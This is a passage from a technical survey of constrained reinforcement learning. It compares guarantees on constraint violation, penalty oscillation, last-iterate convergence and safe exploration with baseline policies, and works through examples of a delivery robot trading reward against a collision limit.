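Liu and colleagues obtain exact feasibility without a simulator in about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where H is now the number of steps in an episode. This is H²/ζ² times the number they need for ε-feasibility. Over K episodes, learning errors add at most about √(SAH³K) to the total excess, while aiming for b − Δ subtracts KΔ. Because KΔ grows faster with K, it offsets the learning errors once K reaches about SAH³/Δ². Setting Δ = εζ/(2H) gives the episode count above.

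As before, the guarantee covers only the mixture the learner returns. Liu and colleagues also point out that the lower bound for learning with a simulator holds for online learning too, because a simulator can generate an online learner's episodes.

For limits on long-run averages, such as the solar-powered sensor's, Wei and colleagues find that exact satisfaction requires 1/ζ² times as much data, where ζ is the slack. Costs in this setting are per-step averages between 0 and 1, so the slack is at most 1, and a slack of 0.1 means 100 times as much data. Wei and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable too, although part of their lower bound covers only learners that sample every action equally often.

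Adding constraints widens the gap between the two standards. With d constraints, Buckley and colleagues give a bound proportional to d for ε-feasibility and to d³ for exact feasibility. Going from one constraint to three would triple the first and multiply the second by 27. The cube may come from the method of proof. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues whose bound for exact feasibility grows only in proportion to d, but with (1 − γ)⁶ in place of (1 − γ)⁵. At γ = 0.99, this older bound is smaller when there are more than ten constraints.

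All these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless when the states are camera images. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024) remove that dependence in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*. They assume that a weighted sum of known features can represent the expected future reward and cost of every policy. Their simulator can restart only from states that the learner has already visited. The number of queries needed to return an exactly feasible policy is polynomial in the number of features and scales as 1/ε³, so halving ε takes eight times as many queries. The assumption about features is demanding because it must hold for every policy, not just good ones.

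### Learning from a fixed data set

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, study the offline setting, where the learner can't collect its own data and has only records of what another policy did. The learner's success depends heavily on how well those records cover the best policy. If the robot's best policy goes fast on 20% of runs but only 1% of the recorded runs were fast, the ratio is 20. Their coefficient C* is roughly the largest such ratio over all states and actions.

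With I constraints, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with no violation, with high probability, from about

(S + I)C* / ((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²)

records, where φ = (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of its largest possible value. If SA is smaller than S + I, it takes the place of S + I. The term S + I appears because some best policy uses at most that many combinations of state and action. This extends the result that a problem with one constraint needs at most one coin.

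The algorithm tightens the constraints and considers only policies that the records cover well enough, which requires a guess at C*. If the guess is too low, the returned policy may violate a constraint. An adaptive version starts with a low guess, checks whether each candidate policy is safe, and doubles the guess until the checks pass and the reward stops improving.

Chen and colleagues also prove that slack is necessary for zero violation from offline data. Without an assumption of slack, for any algorithm and any number N of records, there is a problem with a single constraint where the expected violation is at least of order

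√(SC / ((1 − γ)³N)),

where C is a cap on the coefficient C*. When N is too small for this expression to be meaningful, the violation is instead of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible. More records shrink the violation but never bring it to zero.

In a variant of the robot's problem, suppose b = 0.05 and the robot has two slow routes, one with 0.050 collisions per run and the other with 0.051, and no safer route to mix in. With too few records, the learner can't tell the two apart, so it will sometimes choose the one that violates the constraint. More records would fix this, but the same number would be too few if the routes were closer still.

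The theorem concerns the expected violation, so it does not strictly rule out a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. A learner that breaks the limit with probability δ, by at most 1/(1 − γ), has an expected violation of at most δ/(1 − γ). On the theorem's hard problems, δ can therefore fall no faster than 1/√N. Reducing δ tenfold would take at least a hundred times as many records, whereas with slack the number needed grows only with log(1/δ).

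### Are the two standards interchangeable?

An engineer can get exact feasibility from an algorithm for ε-feasible policies by setting the constraint limit to b − ε instead of b, so the choice between the two standards might seem unimportant.

This keeps the cost within the limit but reduces the reward. With ε = 0.02, the robot aims for a cost of 0.08, where the best possible reward is 6.48. The algorithm may fall short of that by another 0.02, so the total loss can reach 0.34, which is 17 times ε. To get an exactly feasible policy that loses at most 0.02, the engineer has to run the algorithm with a tolerance 17 times smaller, which takes 17², or 289, times as much data.

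More generally, if the ideal penalty near the limit is λ*, the conversion takes about (1 + λ*)² times as much data, so a penalty of 0.1 adds about 21%. When the slack is large compared with the reward at stake, λ* is small and the two standards require nearly the same amount of data.

The engineer also needs to know roughly how much slack there is. The algorithms of Vaswani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues take the slack, or a lower bound on it, as an input. If the engineer's figure is too low, the learner collects more data than necessary. A figure that is too high is more dangerous, because Vaswani and colleagues also use the slack to cap the penalty, and the cap can then be too low. If the robot's penalty were capped at 10, the robot would always take the fast route.

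Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate an unknown slack ζ to within 20%. The learner ignores reward and looks for the policy with the lowest cost. It repeatedly halves its margin of error until the estimated slack, b minus the lowest cost, is at least nine times that margin. This takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples, which is never more than the main learning task needs, up to constants and logarithms. If the slack is zero, the procedure is unlikely ever to stop.

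As the slack shrinks, even confirming that a safe policy is safe takes many more runs. Suppose the operator no longer knows the slow route's collision rate and wants to check that it is within the limit. The estimate's margin of error, set so that the error exceeds it about one time in twenty, must be smaller than the slack. That takes roughly 50 slow runs at b = 0.10, about 1,300 at b = 0.06, and about 130,000 at b = 0.051. At b = 0.05 the slow route still meets the limit, but no number of runs can confirm it, and any tightening of the limit leaves the robot with no policy to choose.

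## Guarantees on averages and the policy that is run

Most of the guarantees so far cover a mixture of the policies from training. The policy that the robot draws from that mixture for a given run may be well over the constraint limit.

Suppose the robot alternates between two policies. In odd-numbered episodes it always goes slow, with 0.05 expected collisions and a reward of 6. In even-numbered episodes it goes fast with probability 0.4, with 0.15 expected collisions and a reward of 7.6. On average it has 0.10 collisions and earns 6.8, the same as the best policy within the limit, but the policy it runs in even-numbered episodes exceeds the limit.

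### Two ways of adding up violations

Let π₁ to π_K be the policies that a learner uses in K episodes. Papers add up their violations in two ways:

signed sum = Σ (C(πₖ) − b)

sum of positive parts = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − b)

An episode below the limit can cancel one above it in the signed sum, but not in the sum of positive parts. Over 1,000 episodes, the alternating robot has a signed sum of 0 and a sum of positive parts of 500 × 0.05 = 25.

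Some papers call the two measures "weak" and "strong" violation, and others call them "soft" and "hard". The sum of positive parts is never smaller than the signed sum, so a bound on it also bounds the signed sum. A bound on the signed sum does not limit the sum of positive parts, which, as Zhou and colleagues note, can grow in proportion to the number of episodes while the signed sum is zero. The signed measure is still in use. Liu and colleagues measure violation by the signed sum, or zero if it is negative, even in their theorem on exact feasibility.

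The choice of measure should depend on how harm accumulates across episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a self-driving car can't make up for crashes by being overly safe in other episodes. But if an operator cares only about the total number of crashes, the signed sum is the right measure. For example, the alternating robot has 100 expected collisions in 1,000 episodes, the same as the best policy within the limit.

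The case for counting only positive parts is stronger where harm grows faster than the excess or can't be undone. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where violations build up mechanical and thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. The positive parts also matter if the robot's permit sets a daily limit, or if different people are in its way on different days.

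### Why the policies oscillate

The primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty λ on cost as it learns, tends to produce this kind of alternation. In the version described earlier, the robot switched immediately to the best route for the current penalty. Many practical versions instead change the policy gradually, which takes less computation per episode. They multiply each action's probability by exp(η × value), then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Here η is the step size, and the value is expected reward minus λ times expected cost.

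The fast route earns 4 more than the slow one and causes 0.25 more collisions, so each update multiplies the robot's odds of going fast by exp(η(4 − 0.25λ)). The penalty λ changes by η times the excess cost, as before. With η = 1, known collision rates, even odds and λ = 0 at the start, the robot goes through a long cycle:

1. **Fast, with a rising penalty.** The odds of going fast grow as long as λ is below 16. The robot soon goes fast almost every time, and λ rises by 0.20 per episode.
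2. **Fast, with too high a penalty.** λ reaches 16 after about 80 episodes, but by then the odds of going fast are enormous. They take another 80 episodes to come back down, and λ climbs to about 32 in the meantime.
3. **Slow, with a falling penalty.** The robot now goes slow almost every time, and λ falls by 0.05 per episode. The odds of going fast keep shrinking until λ is back at 16, and then take just as long to recover. After about 640 slow episodes, λ is close to 0 and the cycle begins again.

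The 160 fast episodes add 160 × 0.20 = 32 to the signed sum, and the 640 slow ones subtract 640 × 0.05 = 32. The two amounts must cancel, because the change in λ is η times the signed sum and λ ends the cycle where it started. A mixture of all the policies in the cycle therefore goes fast on one run in five and has an average cost of 0.10, although nearly every policy in it has a cost of either 0.30 or 0.05. The sum of positive parts still grows by 32 each cycle.

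A smaller step size makes the cycle longer without making the swings smaller. With η = 0.1, the robot goes fast for about 1,600 episodes and then slow for about 6,400.

### Deploying a mixture

To deploy a mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy from training. If the policies are neural networks, this could mean storing thousands of networks, including early ones that can barely perform the task.

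In a small problem with a known model, the engineer can instead compute a single policy with the same expected reward and cost as the mixture. For the robot, this policy goes fast with probability 0.2. But the calculation depends on how often each policy visits each state, which is impractical to work out when the states are camera images.

Engineers therefore usually deploy the last policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives robots as an example of systems that run a single policy after training. If the oscillating robot stops training after 900 episodes, its last policy almost always goes fast, at three times the cost limit. After 1,000 episodes, the last policy almost always goes slow, which is safe but earns 0.8 less than the best policy within the limit. Saving every policy and choosing the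 best would hardly help, because the robot switches between the two extremes in a few episodes and rarely has a policy near the best one within the limit.

A guarantee for the last policy itself is called a last-iterate guarantee.

### The open question and the first answer

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analysed four algorithms for learning in an unknown environment. Two of them use linear programming. They treat the frequency of each state-action pair as an unknown, so the expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. A standard solver can then find the best policy within the limit, including the probabilities for any random choices. The policy exceeds the true limit only because of errors in the estimated model, and the sum of the positive parts of the violations over K episodes grows as √K, ignoring constants and logarithms.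 However, solving a new linear program in every episode is slow when there are many states.

The other two algorithms adjust a penalty, and Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum for them. They attributed the difference to the method's oscillation, not to a weakness in their proof. They left open whether any penalty-based method could make the sum of positive parts grow more slowly than K.

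If the positive parts of the constraint violations sum to at most B, then at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. When B grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, this bound becomes a smaller share of the total. For example, with B = √K and ε = 0.02, at most 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 of a million episodes can be this bad, or 5%. With 100 million episodes, the bound is 0.5%.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer with the augmented Lagrangian, which raises the penalty per unit of cost as the excess grows, from λ at the limit to λ + η × excess above it. The robot no longer has to choose between extremes. With λ = 0 and η = 400, going fast more often is worthwhile until the penalty reaches 16, at an excess of 0.04. The robot then goes fast with probability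 0.36 and has 0.14 expected collisions. The method next raises λ to 16, and the new policy goes fast with probability 0.2, the optimal value under the limit.

Müller and colleagues prove that the sum of positive parts grows as √K in an unknown environment, but their method needs a baseline policy and a lower bound on that policy's margin. The learner first repeats the baseline until it can confirm from its estimated model that the baseline is safe.

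The method also takes a lot of computation. Because the penalty changes with the excess, each episode's planning problem is harder, and the learner solves it through a series of ordinary planning problems. With the settings in the proof, the bound on the number of these ordinary problems grows as the fifth power of the episode number, so the tenth episode after the baseline phase could need 100,000 times as many as the first.

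### Damping the oscillation

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need for a baseline and kept the cheap updates of the primal-dual method. They added two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + τ × entropy(π) + (τ/2)λ²

The first term rewards entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, and so discourages the robot from always going fast or always going slow. The opponent chooses λ to minimise the expression, so the second term discourages large penalties. Each update shrinks λ by a fraction ητ before adding the usual correction. Together, the two terms damp the swings, so the policy can settle.

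The robot settles slightly over the limit because λ shrinks a little with every update and can stay near 16 only if the cost exceeds the limit by τλ each time. With τ = 0.001, it settles at about 0.116 expected collisions. With the best step size, small swings around that point take roughly 17,000 updates to halve. Reducing τ to 0.0001 cuts the excess to 0.0016, but halving the swings then takes about 1.4 million updates.

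Müller and colleagues choose τ and η to balance these effects and prove that the sum of positive parts grows at most as K^0.93. This answered the open question, but the bound is very weak. Even with all constants set to 1, the bound allows an excess of 0.02 in every episode until the number of episodes reaches about 10²⁴.

The method did much better in their experiments. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made reward conflict with the constraint so that oscillation could occur. The original primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. Changing the original method's learning rate changed how fast it oscillated but not how far. The original method did better on the signed measure, which allows cancellation, even though it was less safe.

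These results come from settings chosen by trial. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

### Better bounds

Stradi and colleagues reduced the growth from K^0.93 to √K by changing the rule for the penalty. The penalty is zero when a favourable estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and otherwise jumps to a fixed value high enough that no policy can gain by exceeding the limit. To handle these jumps, they use a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. But the few bad episodes that the √K bound allows can come at any time, even at the end, so the method has no last-iterate guarantee.

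Zuo and colleagues combined the two damping terms with tightening. In the robot example with τ = 0.001, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.084 would bring the settled policy back to 0.10. When only the signed sum matters, a learner can choose a margin large enough to offset the total excess over all episodes. This doesn't work when the positive parts are summed, because margin left over from one episode can't offset an excess in another. Zuo and colleagues therefore start with a large margin and shrink it no faster than the errors it has to cover.

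The sum of the positive parts of the constraint violations stays nearly constant, growing only with logarithms of the number of episodes K. With suitable settings, the policy also provably reaches zero violation eventually, with close to the best reward. The drawback is lost reward, which adds up to order K^(5/6) because the margin makes the learner too cautious in each episode.

The "nearly constant" total can still be large. The proof allows the worst possible violation during an initial phase whose length grows at least as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For five-step episodes, that factor alone is about two million. In experiments with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. Violations stayed close to zero, but this gives little evidence about the margin in the theorem.

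The table compares the methods that use a penalty, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Growth of the sum of positive parts | Last-iterate guarantee | Needs a baseline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original primal-dual, Efroni and colleagues | Can be proportional to K | No | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | No | Yes |
| Two damping terms, Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | Yes | No |
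| Two-valued penalty, Stradi and colleagues | √K | No | No |
| Damping and a shrinking margin, Zuo and colleagues | Nearly constant | Yes | No |

### Large state spaces

The proofs for all of these methods assume that the learner can keep separate estimates for every state. In September 2026, Tran and colleagues extended last-iterate guarantees to problems with too many states for that. In the simplest case, they assume that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Their method stores one compact policy and doesn't need to keep earlier ones.

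For small problems, Tran and colleagues also reduced the number of episodes needed to guarantee that the last policy's violation and lost reward are of order ε. The number fell from about ε⁻¹⁴, in a 2024 analysis by Müller and colleagues, to ε⁻⁶. For ε = 0.1, this is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion, ignoring constant factors.

Most of the improvement comes from the cap on λ. The earlier proof had one error term that shrank as the cap rose and another that grew in proportion to τ times the cap. Keeping both below ε required a cap of order 1/ε and a τ of order ε². Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap is enough if it lies above the value where λ settles. The excess is then exactly τλ, as in the robot's example, so τ only has to be of order ε, and this larger τ damps the swings much faster.

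The new bound is still far from practical. Its factors include H¹⁶/ζ⁶, where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the slack. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, this factor is 10¹⁶. The best known lower bound grows only as ε⁻², so better algorithms or proofs may be possible.

For large problems, the guarantee has another term that grows as the cube root of the error in representing the ideal update with the compact policy. Making this term ten times smaller therefore requires an error a thousand times smaller. Tran and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem, where it oscillated less than the original version, and left neural networks to future work.

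### Violations that remain

The last-iterate guarantee of Tran and colleagues still allows a violation of order ε, so someone who needs an exactly feasible policy has to add a margin, as Zuo and colleagues do.

Likewise, a bound on the sum of positive parts limits the number of bad episodes without identifying them. An operator who knows that at most 5% of a million episodes will exceed the limit by 0.02 can't use that to decide when to keep the robot indoors.

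The guarantee may also cover a different policy from the one that runs during training. The method of Zhou and colleagues plans a policy for each episode but sometimes replaces the planned action with a random one to gather data. The sum of positive parts grows as √K for the planned policies, while the best bound for the policies with random actions is K^(7/8). Over a million episodes, these come to 1,000 and about 180,000, ignoring constants. Neither figure includes all the costs that the learner incurs while reaching the states it samples.

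Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that no algorithm can be safe in every episode if it starts with no knowledge of the costs, because it can discover that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Avoiding violations from the first episode requires prior knowledge, such as a baseline policy.

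## The case for zero violation throughout learning

If the delivery robot learns on a real street and hits someone in its third episode, a safe final policy does not undo the injury. A guarantee about the returned policy does not cover the learning period, and a bound on the total excess over the limit allows all of that excess to occur at the start. A learner that goes fast for its first 1,000 runs causes about 300 collisions, when the limit allows 100. The permit applies from the first run, so the operator may lose it before learning ends.

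Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call a learning algorithm safe only if every policy it runs stays within the limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, define this standard for K episodes as

P(C(πₖ) ≤ b for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability covers all episodes together. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no policy exceeds the limit during learning. A separate 95% guarantee for each episode would be much weaker, since it would allow about 50 policies that exceed the limit in every 1,000 episodes.

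C(π) is still an expected cost, so the robot may crash in episode 3 without breaking the guarantee. If the robot can collide at most once per episode, the zero-violation standard limits the chance of a crash in that episode to 10%, compared with perhaps 30% for an unrestricted learner.

### Why a safe learner needs prior knowledge

Suppose the robot has two routes, A and B. One causes 0.05 collisions per run and the other 0.30, but the operator doesn't know which is which. To stay within the limit of 0.10, the robot must take the safer route with probability at least 0.8. This means taking route A with probability at least 0.8 if A is safer, and at most 0.2 if B is safer. No probability meets both conditions, so any policy for the first episode breaks the limit in one of the two cases.

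Knowing one feasible policy is not enough to learn without violations if that policy has no margin. Suppose the limit is 0.10 collisions. The slow route earns 6 and causes exactly 0.10, while the fast route earns 10 and causes either 0.10 or 0.30. If the true figure is 0.30, taking the fast route with even a one-in-a-thousand probability breaks the limit. A learner that must be safe in both cases therefore cannot try the fast route, so it cannot find out which case it is in.

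Allowing the learner to fail with probability δ does not help much. Until it first gives the fast route some probability, its data look the same whether that route is dangerous or harmless. So if it takes that step with probability at most δ when the route is dangerous, the same bound holds when the route is harmless. In the harmless case, it therefore almost certainly takes the slow route forever and loses 4 units of reward per run, or 40,000 over 10,000 runs.

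The learner's regret is the total reward it loses over all episodes compared with always running the best policy within the limit. Here regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the learner never improves. A useful algorithm has sublinear regret, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Stradi and colleagues credit this impossibility result to *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* by Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), who studied problems such as exploiting an opponent's mistakes in a game. They proved that an algorithm that stays within the threshold at every round with high probability has linear regret in general. According to their conference slides, regret grows in proportion to K if the known policy lies exactly on the limit, but regret of order √K/d is possible if the policy satisfies the limit with a margin d.

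The argument depends on the slow route revealing nothing about the fast one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) generalizes it to a learner that may choose only actions it can show to be safe. If even perfect knowledge of those actions would not prove any others safe, the learner can never try any others, and it loses at least a fixed amount every round.

Some methods learn about untried actions by assuming that they are related to actions already tried. If the robot's collision rate changes only gradually with speed, runs at one speed give information about slightly higher speeds. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian* (2024) describes a family of algorithms that start from a small set of safe choices and expand it, though they can miss good options that they cannot reach safely. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), losses and safety depend on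 the same unknown parameters, so the losses from safe actions help the learner judge untried ones.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) objects that allowing no violations requires strong assumptions about the constraint. Its method avoids these assumptions by accepting violations at a rate that the user can make as small as desired, but not zero.

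Constrained reinforcement learning usually relies on a baseline policy with a known margin below the cost limit. Because the limit applies to expected cost, the learner can use that margin to try unfamiliar policies with a small probability.

### OptPess-LP: run the baseline first

Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave an algorithm called OptPess-LP for a learner that knows a baseline policy and its expected cost c₀. The name stands for optimism about rewards, pessimism about costs, and linear programming. In each episode, the learner does the following:

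1. **Estimate the model.** Use all earlier episodes to estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. Each estimate has an error margin that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state and at that step.
2. **Be optimistic about reward.** Add a bonus to each reward estimate, with a larger bonus for less familiar actions.
3. **Be pessimistic about cost.** Add an error margin to each cost estimate as well.
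4. **Check the baseline.** If the baseline's pessimistic cost is at or above the midpoint between c₀ and b, run the baseline.
5. **Otherwise, explore.** Consider every policy with a pessimistic cost of at most b, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With probability 1 − δ, the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost for every policy in every episode, so any policy the learner picks in step 5 is within the limit.

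Step 4 is needed even though the learner already knows the baseline's cost. Step 5 relies on separate estimates for each state and action, and these are so uncertain at first that even the baseline looks unsafe, and no policy may pass the test. Running the baseline narrows the error margins for the states and actions it usually visits. Once the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint, policies close to it also pass, and the learner can start to explore.

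This can take a long time. For the robot, the midpoint is 0.075. With the algorithm's constants, a million planned runs and δ = 0.05, the robot has to take the slow route about 130,000 times before it may try anything else. It can then take the fast route on only about one run in 360, because its error margin for that untried route is far wider than any possible collision rate. For small baseline margins, the bound on this waiting period grows as 1/(b − c₀)², so halving the margin can make the wait up to four times as long.

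The reward bonus has to be unusually large because pessimism about cost may exclude the best policy. A mixture of the best policy and the baseline does satisfy the pessimistic cost constraint, but it earns less. Liu, Zhou and colleagues enlarge the bonus enough to make up the difference, so that the chosen policy's estimated reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The bonus must be larger when the baseline satisfies the constraint by a smaller margin. If the chosen policy earns less than estimated, running it provides the data that correct the estimate.

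The resulting regret is of order

(H³/(b − c₀)) × √(S³AK),

plus a term that does not grow with K except through logarithms. S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. Earlier algorithms for unknown environments also had regret of order √K, but their violations grew as √K too. OptPess-LP brings the violations down to zero at the price of a larger multiplier on regret.

### S-OPS: mix in the baseline

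Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Optimistic Policy Search or S-OPS, uses the known cost of the baseline directly and can explore from the first episode. It picks a candidate policy that would satisfy the constraint if costs were as low as the data plausibly allow. It then computes w, a pessimistic upper bound on the candidate's true cost. If w is above b, it tosses a coin at the start of the episode and runs the baseline with probability

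(w − b) / (w − c₀),

and the candidate otherwise. This is the smallest probability that keeps the expected cost at or below b when the candidate costs w. Since the true cost is at most w with high probability, the policy that includes the coin toss is within the limit.

For the robot, b = 0.10, the slow route is the baseline with c₀ = 0.05, and the candidate is always to go fast. With no data, w is 1, the highest possible cost. The table shows how the robot's behaviour changes as w falls towards the true value of 0.30:

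| Pessimistic estimate for fast route | Chance of baseline | Chance of fast route | True expected collisions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 6.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 6.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.086 | 6.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 6.80 |

The last row is the best policy within the limit. S-OPS starts to propose mixtures of the two routes once even its optimistic estimate for the fast route exceeds 0.10, but the robot's overall share of fast runs still approaches 0.2.

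With the algorithm's error margins, 100,000 planned runs and δ = 0.05, the pessimistic estimate reaches 0.50 after about 1,500 fast runs. This takes about 18,000 total runs because the robot is allowed to go fast on only 5% to 11% of runs during this period. The robot earns about 6.34 per run over that time, compared with 6.8 for the best policy.

This slow start does not prevent the collisions that happen on the fast trial runs. The 1,500 fast runs cause about 450 collisions whether the robot makes them all at the beginning or S-OPS spreads them over 18,000 runs. Making them all at the beginning would give the first 1,500 runs three times the permitted collision rate. With S-OPS, nobody who meets the robot early in its training faces a higher expected risk than the permit allows, and the operator can stop at any point with the expected total of collisions within the limit.

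That benefits the people on the street, but as with any mixture, the benefit depends on counting the coin toss as part of the policy.

### The price of a small margin

If the operator can guarantee only that the slow route causes at most 0.08 collisions, the known margin d is 0.02, which is less than the slack ζ of 0.05. In its first episode, S-OPS can then go fast with a probability of only 0.022 instead of 0.053. It also keeps using the 0.08 bound for the rest of learning, no matter how much data it collects on the slow route.

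Stradi and colleagues' original bound on the regret of S-OPS grew as √K/d² for d below 1. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi improved this to √K/d without changing the mixing rule. The earlier proof counted the full uncertainty about the candidate in every episode. The new proof weights that uncertainty by the probability that the candidate runs, which is small in the episodes where the uncertainty is large.

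Zuo and Stradi also gave a new algorithm, MA-OPS, that looks for a better baseline before it tries to earn reward. (MA stands for "margin-adaptive".) The search works like this:

1. **Estimate the best possible margin.** Use optimistic cost estimates to find the policy that seems to have the most room below the limit. With high probability, this estimate is at least ζ.
2. **Check the current baseline.** If its known margin d is at least half the estimate, keep it and stop.
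3. **Check the new policy.** Use pessimistic cost estimates to work out what margin it definitely has. If that is at least half the optimistic estimate, make it the new baseline and stop.
4. **Otherwise, try it.** Run the new policy, mixed with the old baseline as in S-OPS so that the expected cost stays within b. Update the estimates after each run of the new policy, and repeat.

With high probability, the search keeps every episode within the limit and ends with a known margin of at least ζ/2. For the robot, the new baseline may still be the slow route, but with a more accurate bound on its cost. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes.

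The total regret is of order

√K/ζ + 1/(dζ),

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. (Zuo and Stradi write ρ for the slack ζ and T for the number of episodes.) The known margin d now appears only in a term that doesn't grow with K. For a million runs with d = 0.02 and ζ = 0.05, the formula gives 21,000, compared with 50,000 for √K/d. If the operator could guarantee a margin of only 0.001, the figures would be 40,000 and a million.

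### Why the price is unavoidable

Zuo and Stradi prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve the dependence on K, d and ζ by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a separate construction for each term.

The √K/ζ term arises when a cost is too close to the limit to distinguish from it. Suppose the fast route causes either 0.1000 or 0.1003 collisions per run. Even after a million runs, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.0003, so the robot cannot reliably tell the two rates apart. To be safe in either case, it must take the slow route on about 0.6% of runs throughout. If the true rate is 0.1000, these slow runs are unnecessary and lose about 24,000 units of reward over a million runs.

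The 1/(dζ) term arises because the robot doesn't know which of two attractive options is safe. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions, the baseline causes 0.09, and two shortcuts both earn more reward. One shortcut causes 0.05 collisions and the other 0.25, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it splits its shortcut runs equally between them, those runs average 0.15 collisions, so it can take shortcuts on at most one run in six. If the baseline caused 0.099 collisions, it could take them on at most one run in 51.

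In general, the learner needs about 1/ζ² trials to tell the shortcuts apart, but it can try them in only a fraction d/ζ of its episodes, so it needs about 1/(dζ) episodes in total. It runs the baseline in most of these and loses reward by doing so. As d approaches zero, the number of episodes needed grows without bound, which is again the impossibility result of Bernasconi and colleagues.

### Learning without a known baseline

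Some algorithms allow violations in the early episodes but bound how much occurs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer one, OptPess-PrimalDual, as a companion to OptPess-LP. The learner knows that some policy has an expected cost of c₀, but not which one. It adjusts a penalty on cost, as in the primal-dual method, and estimates costs optimistically, so it readily tries unfamiliar actions that may be dangerous. To compensate, it tightens the cost limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number.

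Its total violation stays below a constant, however long learning continues. But this total is only a signed sum, and the constant can be very large. The bound in the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode of an early phase, which lasts until the tightening has fallen to half of b − c₀. For the robot, with δ = 0.05, this phase would last about 1.8 million runs.

The method does have a practical advantage, because it needs only ordinary planning in each episode, whereas OptPess-LP has to solve a linear program with a variable for every state, action and step.

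Stradi and colleagues designed CV-OPS for the same situation, with a total violation that counts only the excesses. The algorithm first uses some episodes to look for a policy with slack. One part chooses policies to reduce the violation while another picks the constraint that they violate most. When the measured slack is clearly larger than the possible error, CV-OPS takes the mixture of all the policies so far as its baseline and switches to S-OPS. The total violation is of order 1/ζ⁴, which is 160,000 for the robot before other factors.

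*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also from October 2026, studies a learner that balances several rewards, such as delivery speed and energy use. If the learner knows a baseline policy and that policy's cost, every policy it runs stays within the limit with high probability. If it knows the policy but not the cost, it can still avoid all violations by estimating the cost cautiously. If it knows neither, it needs an initial estimation phase that may be unsafe, and the total violation is at most a constant. The "zero constraint violation" in the paper's full title doesn't apply to this last case.

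One version of this method explores safely before the user has decided how to weigh the rewards. The user can then get a safe policy for any weighting from the same data, without sending the robot out again when priorities change. This reuse makes safe exploration more worthwhile.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and assumes margins below 1. For OptPess-PrimalDual, d stands for b − c₀:

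| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Regret over K episodes | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A baseline and its cost | √K/d + 1/d² | None |
| S-OPS | A baseline and a bound on its cost | √K/d | None |
| MA-OPS | A baseline and a bound on its cost | √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost that some policy achieves | √K/d + 1/d² | Constant signed total |
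| CV-OPS | Only that some policy has slack | √K/ζ² + 1/ζ⁴ | Sum of excesses of order 1/ζ⁴ |

### Where a baseline comes from

Stradi and colleagues say that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a system that recommends products or bids in auctions, but less helpful for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous. For driving, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a cautious rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits.

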